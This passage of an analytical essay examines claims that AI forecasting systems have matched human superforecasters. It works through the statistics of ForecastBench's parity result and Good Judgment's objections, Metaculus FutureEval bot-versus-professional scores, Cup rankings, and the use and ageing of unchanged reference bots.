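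With many AI entries, one could also match the superforecasters by luck. One respondent to the February survey wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If twenty systems are all 0.009 worse than the superforecasters, and luck shifts each system's score independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the luckiest system will, on average, score about level with the superforecasters. The effect is smaller on ForecastBench because systems that answer the same questions share much of their luck. Luck is also a less likely explanation for Cassi's result because an earlier version of its system had already tied for the best AI score in March.

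### The connection between 2024 and 2026

The comparison uses market prices to connect the market questions from the two years, and a series of intermediate models to connect the data questions. The p-value would not reflect systematic errors in either connection, because each resampling of the questions repeats them.

For market questions, the comparison assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, Cassi's lead is more impressive than it looks. But if the newer questions come from markets with less trading, their prices may be easier to beat. Cassi leads the superforecasters by only 0.005, so a change of that size in price accuracy could double the lead or eliminate it.

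The mix of questions matters less, since Dominus's correction for it changed the superforecasters' margin only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But that correction can't show whether markets became more accurate between the two years.

For data questions, the connecting models may get slightly worse as they age, which would make newer questions look harder than they are. In the previous section's example, this error reached 0.01 over two years, or 0.005 on the overall score. An error of that size would make Cassi's system look better by more than the measured gap, which is only about a quarter of a standard error (p = 0.41).

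### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, responded on 24 July. *Not So Fast* argues that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline" from 2024. The objection is fair if the claim is about how AI compares with the best human teams today, since superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI. But a fixed human standard is useful for measuring AI progress. Its weakness for that purpose is the uncertain link between the two sets of questions, and the age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the link has to span more time.

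Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", which is only partly right. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and first asked each to forecast 20 random questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss every question, and forecast questions beyond their own 20. Still, each question received only eight forecasts on average, and some received only three. Good Judgment says that even its most basic projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question and let them update as news arrives. A better-resourced human team might well have scored better than 0.096.

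A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a group's median is unfair to the model. The median usually beats most of the group's members because their errors partly cancel. The complaint applies to GPT-4.5 in October 2025 but much less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts. The two complaints show that "superforecaster level" depends on how many people take part and how they work together. On ForecastBench, it means the median forecast of about eight people after a few days of work.

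Another objection is that the data questions come from public templates, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024 but which some developers have since built tools for, as an earlier section described. The institute accepts a related point, that models may have a natural advantage on questions that involve looking up data and calculating base rates. It therefore considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment in some ways, and gives particular weight to Cassi's lead on them.

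Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really data questions. Its examples are whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The climate example fits well, since past records provide a good base rate. The football example is less convincing, because being able to look up an outcome afterwards doesn't make it easy to predict. The institute could test the claim by sorting the market questions by type and reporting Cassi's margin for each, but with so few resolved human forecasts, the comparison within each type would be very noisy.

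As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment says that superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. For example, in September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064, and it would have been worse by about 0.15 if there had been no cut. The central bank normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so it would take many years to show a reliable advantage of this size.

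The institute had already published several of these caveats in its July post. It said that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than a win for AI. Good Judgment objects partly to the emphasis, since the institute promoted the result on social media with a bolder headline.

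### Copying the market price

Systems on the tournament leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, and Good Judgment asks whether the best ones do more than repeat it. At least one leading model, GPT-4.5, did little more than that. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A skilled independent forecaster would also tend to agree with an accurate market, but GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

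Copying makes progress hard to see because a copier's score depends almost entirely on the market's accuracy. A new model that copies will score about the same as an old one that copies, even if the new one is much better at forecasting. This may be why GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was still ahead of newer models on market questions that October. Scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when the prompt included prices, compared with 0.036 a year on the leaderboard for models without prices or tools.

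Dominus measured how much the displayed price helps by comparing entries the institute had run twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Over 30 runs, the median gain was 15.7 points on the Brier Index. The models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

A forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on 11 August 2026. The market questions had an average difficulty of 0.0769, and the displayed price scores 0.0076 worse because it is ten days old, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.0845. The square root of that is 0.2907, which gives an index of (1 − 0.2907) × 100 = 70.93. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored no better. The institute's own models also scored lower on average even when they had the price, so their changes to it made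 their forecasts worse.

Copying market prices cannot explain the top scores. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than copying would have, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more. A system with internet access could look up a newer price, but even submitting the price from the due date would have scored only 72.3. Cassi's system may still start from the price and adjust it, as the name of its March entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", suggests. The superforecasters could do the same, because they also saw a price on all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

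Proving that any particular entry beats the market is harder. Dominus tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market price on the due date. With so many tests, some entries will look significantly better than the market by luck. Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

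If only one entry beats the market, the correction requires its p-value to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. With 2,000 resamples, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.0005, so a lone winner could not have passed however accurate it was. The due-date price is also harder to beat than the older price that the entries saw. As with the parity test, the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a real advantage.

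Dominus argues that it is fair to read the results for Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction, because others had singled them out several weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for a high score on largely the same questions. A fairer test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

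### Information that the price lacks

A forecaster can have a worse Brier score than the market and still have information that isn't reflected in the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint from June 2026, tries to measure that information. Its unnamed authors work at Vaticinus Research and develop forecasting systems. They first predict each outcome from the price alone, then add the forecaster's probability as a second predictor and measure how much the average log score improves.

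Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding a language model's forecast improved the log score by only about 0.001, with no upward trend. Adding a superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09. If the price gives the eventual outcome a 60% chance, an improvement of 0.09 is like raising that to about 66%, while 0.001 would barely change it.

The superforecasters' result comes from 23 people and 56 market questions in a single round, and the preprint warns against treating it as an estimate for superforecasters in general. The models' results come mostly from the institute's standard set, which uses simple prompts. Outside systems with search and other tools did somewhat better, although the preprint calls that evidence fragile. The preprint's data end in May 2026, when Cassi's July system had only just entered. The preprint supports the view that models given simple prompts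 add little to the market price, but it is weak evidence about the systems behind the parity claim.

### A new human round

Some later accounts of the July result made stronger claims than the original. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) still described AI and skilled humans as "statistically indistinguishable" on ForecastBench. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters but now thought that it was close. By 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was citing the July post and a Metaculus contest as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, though the post supports "equal" better than "beat".

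The human forecasts will start to age again as soon as the new superforecaster round ends, so Good Judgment expects the round to "merely reset the clock". But if the superforecasters and the leading systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute can compare them without market prices or intermediate models. Metaculus already does this with its own professional forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie there (p = 0.935).

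The new round would also need more questions than the last one to settle the question of whether AI has matched superforecasters. If the difference between the two sides' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, as in the earlier example of shared questions, 200 independent questions would give a 95% interval of about ±0.014. That margin equals almost a year of progress at the October rate. With 1,000 questions, it would shrink to about ±0.006.

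A new round could also test the difficulty adjustment. The institute could invite many of the same superforecasters, give them the same amount of time, and compare their adjusted scores from 2024 and 2026. If the scores differed by much more than luck could explain, either the forecasters had changed or the adjustment had drifted. Asking some of them to work without AI tools would help distinguish these explanations.

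## Bots against professionals in Metaculus FutureEval

Since 2024, Metaculus has paid professional forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as AI bots. The series, now called FutureEval, uses live questions because Metaculus distrusted tests on past events, whose outcomes can leak to the systems being tested. Within a season, bots and Pros can be compared on the questions they share, without the estimates of question difficulty used for the ForecastBench parity claim. But measuring progress requires comparing seasons, which have different questions.

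### How the contest works

The Spring 2026 season ran from 7 January to 15 April, and Metaculus published the analysis in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). A new question opened to bots every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Altogether, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Metaculus chose about a third of the questions at random for ten Pros, who had three days to answer each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. After Metaculus dropped one ambiguous question, 99 shared questions remained.

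For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking the ten best bots on the shared questions would have partly selected for luck and inflated the team's score on those questions. Under this rule, the team excludes Cassi AI's bot, which came sixth over all 297 questions, and includes a bot called laertes, which finished outside the overall top ten.

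Metaculus picks a new team every season, so the series tracks the best bots available rather than any particular system. The number of bots entered grew from 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 173 in Spring 2026 and 274 in Summer 2026. If bots' skill is normally distributed and that distribution doesn't change, the ten best of 173 are on average about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the ten best of 96. Some of the team's improvement could therefore come from a larger pool of entrants.

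### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus ranks individual forecasters by peer score:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others).

Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, so their peer scores are about 38, −5 and −33. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, as Metaculus intended. FutureEval uses spot peer scores, which count only the forecasts standing when the question closes.

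For the contest between the two teams, Metaculus calculates the same score with only two participants. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to "no". A negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means 99% as much.

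The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the head-to-head score is the bot team's log score minus the Pro team's, times 100. If a question is hard, both log scores are bad, and subtraction removes the part they share. Suppose the Pros give an event 12%, the bots give it 10%, and it happens. Multiplied by 100, the Pros' log score is −212 and the bots' is −230, so the head-to-head score is −18.

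For numeric questions, the same formula uses the probability density at the actual value instead of the probability. Densities can be above 1, so log scores on these questions can be positive, although Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes that the site limits how sharply peaked a forecast can be.

### The results so far

Metaculus has published six comparisons of bots with professional forecasters, and the first four each covered a calendar quarter. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the published intervals, except for Summer 2026, where both the standard error and the interval are calculated from the p-value that Wilson reports.

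| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 5.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 5.4 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | about 3.2 |

Bots and Pros had 93 questions in common in Q2 2025 and 99 in Spring 2026. A bot tournament also ran in Fall 2025, but the series has no Pro comparison for it.

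The bots' score fell 8.7 points from Q3 2024 to Q2 2025, but the standard error of that change was 6.9, so luck could easily explain it. Metaculus warned that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout those first four seasons. With about a hundred questions a season and errors of this size, only a change of 13 points or more would have been hard to attribute to luck.

The rise from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026 was much larger, at 18.8 points with a standard error of 4.7. Luck alone would produce a change that big about once in 10,000 times. The score rose another point between Spring and Summer, which Wilson found to be well within the range of luck (p = 0.784). A 95% interval for that change runs from about 6 points worse to 8 points better, so the bots may have improved substantially or slipped back.

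These intervals are too narrow if several shared questions depended on the same event. Metaculus gave lower weights to some related questions in the bots-only part of the tournament, but gave every shared question a weight of 1. The published p-values are not directly comparable, because the 0.247 for Spring is one-sided and the 0.935 for Summer is two-sided. The two-sided figure for Spring would be 0.49.

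The individual rankings moved in the same direction, but more gradually. In Q2 2025 all ten Pros finished above every bot. In Spring 2026 nine did, and in Summer four did, with Pros taking six of the top ten places. These rankings add up each forecaster's peer scores, so bots lose ground when they miss questions. In Spring, the best bot, GreeneiBot2, finished 90 points behind the ninth Pro, but it answered 94 questions to the Pro's 98. Their average scores per question were almost identical, at 20.5 and 20.6.

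The Pros can still look stronger as individuals than as a team, because they read one another's forecasts before the question closes. Each Pro's forecast therefore already includes some of the benefit of teamwork, while a bot gets that benefit only when Metaculus takes the median of the bots' forecasts. In Spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers the team's score, and in Summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

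The Pros also won more often than the average suggests. They had the better score on 64% of the Spring questions, and if both sides were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But winning more questions doesn't prove greater accuracy. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 75%. The Pros win whenever the event happens, but they lose by more when it doesn't, and the bots come out 0.6 points ahead on average. Metaculus saw the same pattern in Spring, when many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average therefore depends heavily on a few surprises. If the bots had gained another 100 points on a single question, the average would have moved by one point, almost the whole gap.

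### Why difficulty does not fully cancel

Like ForecastBench's market adjustment, subtraction doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, because the same mistake lowers the bots' score more on some questions than on others. Suppose the Pros always know the true chance and the bots always double the odds. If the true chance is 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the bots use 3 to 1 and forecast 75%. If the true chance is 97%, they forecast 98.5%.

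| True chance | Bots' forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 22 | −47 | −5.4 | 34 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 | −68 | −0.6 | 12 |

The bots make the same mistake in both rows, but they lose more than nine times as many points for it on the uncertain question. If 20% of the pool is near-certain questions, the bots lose 4.4 points on average, and if 80% is, they lose 1.5. The gap shrinks by two-thirds even though the bots have not improved and the Pros are still perfect.

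Whether an easier pool shrinks the gap depends on the kind of mistake the bots make. Suppose they are instead too cautious by ten percentage points on every question. They lose 2 points by saying 50% when the true chance is 60%, but 6 points by saying 87% when it is 97%, so a shift towards near-certain questions would widen the gap. An analyst has to know how the bots err to tell which way a change in the pool moves the score.

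### What the spread of the scores reveals

The published intervals imply that scores on individual questions varied less than half as much in Spring 2026 as in Q2 2025. The Q2 2025 interval extends 8.61 points either side of the average. Dividing by 1.99, the multiplier for a 95% interval with this many questions, gives a standard error of 4.3. Multiplying that by the square root of 93, the number of questions, gives a standard deviation of about 42 points for scores on single questions. The same calculation for Spring 2026 gives about 18.

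The spread could have fallen because the teams' forecasts were closer together. If every question had a true chance of 60%, a spread of 42 points would mean the teams' odds typically differed by a factor of 2.4, and a spread of 18 would mean a factor of 1.4. Alternatively, the teams could have disagreed as much as before, but on easier questions, as in the table above. For this to explain the whole fall, the easier questions would need a true chance of about 95% instead of 60%.

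That would be an extreme change, and the limited evidence on difficulty suggests that the questions became harder instead. In the bot tournament, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved no in Q2 2025, compared with 67% in Spring 2026. A forecaster who knew only these shares would have expected a worse Brier score in Spring 2026 (0.22) than in Q2 2025 (0.16). The shares are only a rough guide to difficulty.

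Closer agreement between bot and Pro forecasts doesn't necessarily mean the bots are better either. The Pros may have started using the same AI models as the bots. Both teams may also have relied on the same public forecasts, since some FutureEval questions appear on the main Metaculus site. In a survey after Q2 2025, seven of 19 bot makers told Metaculus that their bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. If two teams follow the same source, their head-to-head score will be near zero whatever their skill.

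The Summer season's standard error of about 3.2 implies a spread of about 32 points per question if the teams again shared about 100 questions, which is much closer to the 2025 level than to the Spring one. In the doubled-odds example, the expected loss is roughly proportional to the square of the spread, whether the spread falls because the questions get easier or because the bots' errors get smaller. Scaling the 20-point gap of Q2 2025 in this way gives a predicted gap of about 4 points in Spring and about 11 in Summer.

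A 4-point gap is within the Spring interval, so the Spring result could reflect similar forecasts from the two teams or easy questions. An 11-point gap is well outside the Summer interval. The teams apparently disagreed a good deal in Summer, and the bots did about as well as the Pros where they disagreed. The Summer result is better evidence than the Spring result that the bots really gained on the Pros, but it depends on the assumed number of questions, and one or two large surprises can inflate a season's spread.

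### What the published forecasts could settle

Metaculus released the individual forecasts, scores and analysis code for Q2 2025, and it offers tournament data to researchers on request. With the same files for 2026, an analyst could group the questions by how close the Pro team's forecast was to 50%. If the questions became easier, a larger share of them would fall in the groups farthest from 50%. If the bot and Pro teams' forecasts moved closer together, the difference between their odds would shrink within each group.

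The analyst could then recalculate the 2026 score with the 2025 mix of groups. Suppose that in 2025 the bots scored −30 on uncertain questions and −10 on near-certain ones, with half the questions of each kind, for an average of −20. If 90% of the 2026 questions were near-certain and the bots had not improved, they would average −12. A change in the mix alone could not raise the average above −10, so a score of −1.25 would require better results in at least one group.

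The Pros' forecasts are an imperfect way to sort the questions, since better-informed Pros will be more certain about the same question. The analyst could check the sorting against forecasts from one of the in-house bots that Metaculus runs with an unchanged model and prompt. To find out which team's performance changed, the analyst would also need to compare both teams' forecasts with the outcomes at each level of probability. If the Pros were well calibrated in both seasons and the bots only in the second, the bots probably improved. If the Pros' calibration got worse, that decline accounts for part of the bots' gain.

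### Changes in the contest

The head-to-head score uses the Pro team as a fixed standard, but Metaculus suspected that the team was getting better in 2025. The Pros it asked said that learning to work together and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools. If the Pros continued to improve, the series understates the bots' progress. But the next published comparison came half a year later, and if the team had lost members or practice by then, the series would overstate that progress. Comparing the bots only with Pros who took part in both seasons would remove the effect of new members, but not of practice.

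The question types changed as well. The two 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions, and Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions in 2025. These are the bot team's scores for each type:

| Question type | Q2 2025: questions | Q2 2025: score | Spring 2026: questions | Spring 2026: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 55 | −14.8 | 63 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 17 | −32.9 | 9 | −5.02 |
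| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 27 | 3.47 |

The new question types partly explain why the bots looked worse in 2025 than in 2024. On yes/no questions alone, their Q2 2025 score of −14.8 is within the intervals for both 2024 seasons. The change in question mix explains only about 1.3 points of the 18.8-point rise from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026. If the bots had kept their Q2 2025 score on each type but faced the Spring 2026 mix, they would have averaged −18.7 instead of −20.0.

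The numeric gain may partly reflect better handling of the answer format. In Q2 2025, the prompt for the in-house bots, three of which were in the bot team, didn't mention the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions. Metaculus improved this later. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bots also raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers in a forecast meant for a continuous scale, although their forecasts were no better informed. To do the same, people would have had to draw a spike at each whole number by hand. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it noticed them. Even without the numeric questions, the gap fell from about 19 points to about 3, so these problems can't explain most of the change.

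The Pros had two days per question in Q2 2025 and three in Spring 2026. The extra day allows more research, but it can also make a Pro's forecast older by the time the question closes. If a Pro answers on the first day and never updates, a bot that answers just before the close has almost three more days of news. The times of the Pros' last revisions would show how often this happened, and whether the bots did better on those questions.

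Fewer rules may have changed between Spring and Summer 2026, since Metaculus (2026) announced before the Summer season that it planned no new question types. The two 2026 scores should therefore be easier to compare with each other than with those from 2025. The 2024 scores are the least comparable, because in early 2025 Metaculus also simplified how it selects the bot team.

### The Metaculus Cup

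Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that runs three times a year. Bots can't win prizes there, but they answer the same questions as the human entrants, who range from casual visitors to some of the site's best forecasters. Entrants decide how many questions to answer, and their scores add up over the season. Someone who averages 25 points on 20 questions gets 500, while a bot that averages 11 points on 50 questions gets 550 and finishes higher. A bot can easily answer every question, so its rank partly reflects how many it answered.

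Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports how its in-house bots ranked among all entrants and among those who answered more than 75% of the questions. The bots used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first two Cups and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the third.

| Cup | Bot's place | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 (top 7%) | 51 (top 73%) |
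| Fall 2025 | 23rd | 539 (top 4%) | 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 (top 3%) | 54 (top 61%) |

Measured against all entrants, the bots improved each time. But from Fall to Spring the bot dropped ten places, and its percentage improved only because twice as many people entered. Most of the new entrants answered too few questions to compete for the top places. Among the committed forecasters, the bot did slightly worse in Spring than in Fall. Everyone answered the same questions, and the misleading trend came from a change in the opponents.

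The strongest outside bots have done much better. Preseen's bot came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, the bot laertes led the unfinished Summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human forecaster with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots equal human forecasters. A single Cup also has only a few leading bots and people, so a handful of questions can change their order.

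The Cup could still provide evidence of progress if an analyst followed people who enter season after season. The analyst would score each bot head-to-head against each regular entrant on only the questions both answered, then compare the average scores across seasons. Newcomers and skipped questions would no longer affect the result directly, but the regulars may improve with practice and may still choose questions that suit them.

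## Bots and weather models kept unchanged as a reference

If an evaluator enters the same bot in the Metaculus Cup every season, with the same model, prompt and search tool, changes in its score should come mainly from differences in the questions. The evaluator can then compare other forecasters across seasons by how far they beat the bot. People who enter every season are a less steady reference because they may get better with practice.

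### Metaculus's in-house bots

Metaculus has entered its own simple bots in its tournaments since 2024. Each one searches for news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast. The prompt has the model note the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The bots differ mainly in the language model they use, and a few are used to test other search tools.

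Metaculus ran 11 of these bots in the first quarter of 2025, 42 in the second and 65 in Spring 2026. Metaculus ranked the 65 by their peer scores against one another. These are five of the top nine:

| Place | Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| 2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
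| 3 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2, standard effort | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |

OpenAI's o3 had also competed in Q2 2025, when it was clearly the best of the in-house bots and came second among all 96 entrants. By Spring 2026, three in-house bots with newer models were slightly ahead of it. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the newer models are slightly better forecasters or o3 got worse because it had less information about recent events.

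The best in-house bot also dropped in the full tournament, from 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025 to 18th of 173 in Spring 2026. It used a different model each time, so its drop mostly shows that other developers were building better tools around similar models.

### Two bots over four seasons

Metaculus has published the ranks of two in-house bots over the first four seasons. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (2025) called the GPT-4o bot a "good, stable control" and took its falling rank as a sign that other bots were improving.

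| Season | GPT-4o bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 (top 7%) | 13th of 55 (top 24%) |
| Q4 2024 | 17th of 44 (top 39%) | 42nd of 44 (top 95%) |
| Q1 2025 | 44th of 45 (top 98%) | 34th of 45 (top 76%) |
| Q2 2025 | 82nd of 96 (top 85%) | 54th of 96 (top 56%) |

The two bots give conflicting evidence. Over the first three seasons, the GPT-4o bot fell almost to the bottom of the field, which suggests the field improved quickly. But from Q4 2024 the Claude bot rose relative to the field, which suggests the field got worse.

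Ranks are a poor measure here because they depend on who else enters. Metaculus pointed out that a newcomer starts in the middle of the table with zero points. A bot with a negative total can therefore rank below a newcomer that has answered only a few questions. The field also changed in Q2 2025, when Metaculus added about 30 in-house bots, some with weak models.

Average scores are more informative. In Q4 2024 the GPT-4o bot had an average peer score of 1.3, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 6.1, according to Metaculus. In Q1 2025 it averaged −5.5, with an interval from −9.6 to −1.5, Wilson and Bash reported for the company. The fall of 6.8 points is about twice its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But Metaculus had revised the prompt and added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which may have suited this bot less than others. Metaculus found only "weak evidence" that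 bots had improved on yes/no questions.

### How ageing distorts the comparison

A language model learns most of its facts during training, so an unchanged model knows less about current events as time passes. In the first section's example, B's score improved from 0.22 to 0.14 between the rounds, so the second round looked 0.08 easier and C came out 0.01 worse than A. If outdated knowledge made B's second score 0.03 worse, B would otherwise have scored 0.11, and the second round was 0.11 easier. C, who scored 0.13 in that round, would then have scored 0.24 on the first round's questions, 0.04 worse than A's 0.20.

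An ageing reference therefore makes new systems look better than they are, which is the result their developers hope to see.

Access to news should slow the ageing but may not stop it. A bot that can search may still miss important recent events or rely on outdated assumptions. Metaculus cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from daily news. Over four years, language models' performance on it fell by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Those tests used past events, and the percentages don't convert directly into peer scores, so they can't be used to correct for ageing in Metaculus's bots.

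### Other changes to an unchanged bot

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Metaculus says this happened to GPT-4o while its bot was serving as a control. Such updates can change forecasting scores a lot. In Q4 2024 Metaculus ran two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June and October. The older version had an average peer score of −9.9 and the newer one 3.6. If an evaluator's reference bot had switched from the older version to the newer one under the same name, the evaluator would have mistaken the bot's large improvement for easier questions.

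A model's settings also affect its score. In Spring 2026 Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 11.3 and 4.6. An evaluator therefore needs to record the model's exact version and settings as well as its name.

Developers also retire models, which ends their use as a reference. A model with open weights is safer because the evaluator can keep a copy and run it for as long as suitable hardware is available. Metaculus used one such model, DeepSeek-R1, in eleven bots in Spring 2026 to compare search setups.

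The scores of those eleven bots also leave the effect of a search tool uncertain. The version with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 and the one with the news service AskNews averaged 3.2, but the 95% interval for Sonar Pro ran from −2.0 to 9.0. The GPT-4o control switched from Perplexity to AskNews between its first two seasons. The switch probably made little difference, but a change of several points is hard to rule out.

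Even if a bot keeps the same search service, the service may improve. If this raises the reference bot's score by two points, an evaluator who assumes the bot is unchanged will conclude that the questions got easier. New systems that use the same service will get no credit for their own two-point gain, while systems that use another service will look two points worse than they are. To separate these effects, the evaluator could save the articles that each search returned and give old and new models the same set.

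Another problem is that a fixed prompt may suit some models better than others. In Q1 2025, an outside developer's bot, twsummerbot, used GPT-4o and its smaller version with better prompts and tools, and averaged 5.5. Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot averaged −5.5. If newer models need less help from a prompt, a simple prompt will lower older models' scores more and exaggerate progress. But if a prompt from 2024 hinders newer models, it will hide some of their progress.

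Optimising a prompt once doesn't guarantee better forecasts on live questions. Metaculus used automated optimisation to improve a prompt for GPT-4.1, and the new prompt did better in testing against the site's crowd forecasts. On live questions in Fall 2025, however, it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary prompt. An evaluator can measure how much the prompt matters by running the old and new models on the same questions, each with both an old and a new prompt. If the gap between models is similar with either prompt, the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain the progress.

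### The FutureEval model leaderboard

Metaculus also has a leaderboard that puts models from different seasons on one scale. It covers most of the site's open forecasting questions and uses the in-house bots, so it compares models given a simple prompt rather than the elaborate systems that outside developers build.

In Metaculus's outline of the method, head-to-head scores compare each pair of models on the same questions. Metaculus then combines these comparisons into one skill score per model, with GPT-4o's score set to zero. It counts a model's forecasts only for the first year after the model starts forecasting, because models tend to get worse with age. ForecastBench has a similar limit.

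The outline does not specify how Metaculus combines the comparisons, but least squares is a standard method. Suppose a middle model beats GPT-4o by 8 points on average, a new model beats the middle one by 6, and the new model beats GPT-4o by 11. These results are slightly inconsistent, because the first two gaps add up to 14 rather than 11. If GPT-4o's score is set to 0 and all three comparisons count equally, least squares gives the middle model a score of 7 and the new one 12. Each predicted gap is one point away from the observed gap. In practice, comparisons based on more questions should count for more.

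Each comparison uses questions that both models answered, so this method doesn't require estimating how hard each question was. It can compare a model from 2026 with GPT-4o through models that overlapped with both. But ageing still affects the result, even with the one-year limit.

Suppose every model loses *d* points a month after its release. On any given day, a model released six months after another has lost 6*d* points less. The observed gap between them is therefore

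gap = difference in skill at release + *d* × months between releases.

This gap stays the same as both models age, so a one-year limit does not reduce it. The limit helps only if models lose accuracy faster as they get older. The error also adds up along a chain of models, so the leaderboard's trend is too steep by *d* points a month.

Comparisons between bots can't determine *d*, because faster ageing combined with slower progress would produce exactly the same gaps. A developer could, for example, estimate it by training two otherwise identical models on data that end at different dates and comparing their forecasts on the same new questions.

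In its May 2026 synthesis, Metaculus estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. If ageing accounted for 0.2 of that, the models' skill at release would be improving by only 0.7, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole 0.9 to better judgment. The other 0.2 would still be useful to someone who wants a forecast today, because a newer model has more recent knowledge.

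### Checking the scale against one season

The Spring 2026 ranking is a rough check on the leaderboard because many models appear in both. The table compares these models' leads over o3 in the Spring ranking with their leads in a June 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard from Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

| Model | Lead over o3 in Spring 2026 | Lead over o3 on the leaderboard |
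|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 2.9 | 2.5 |
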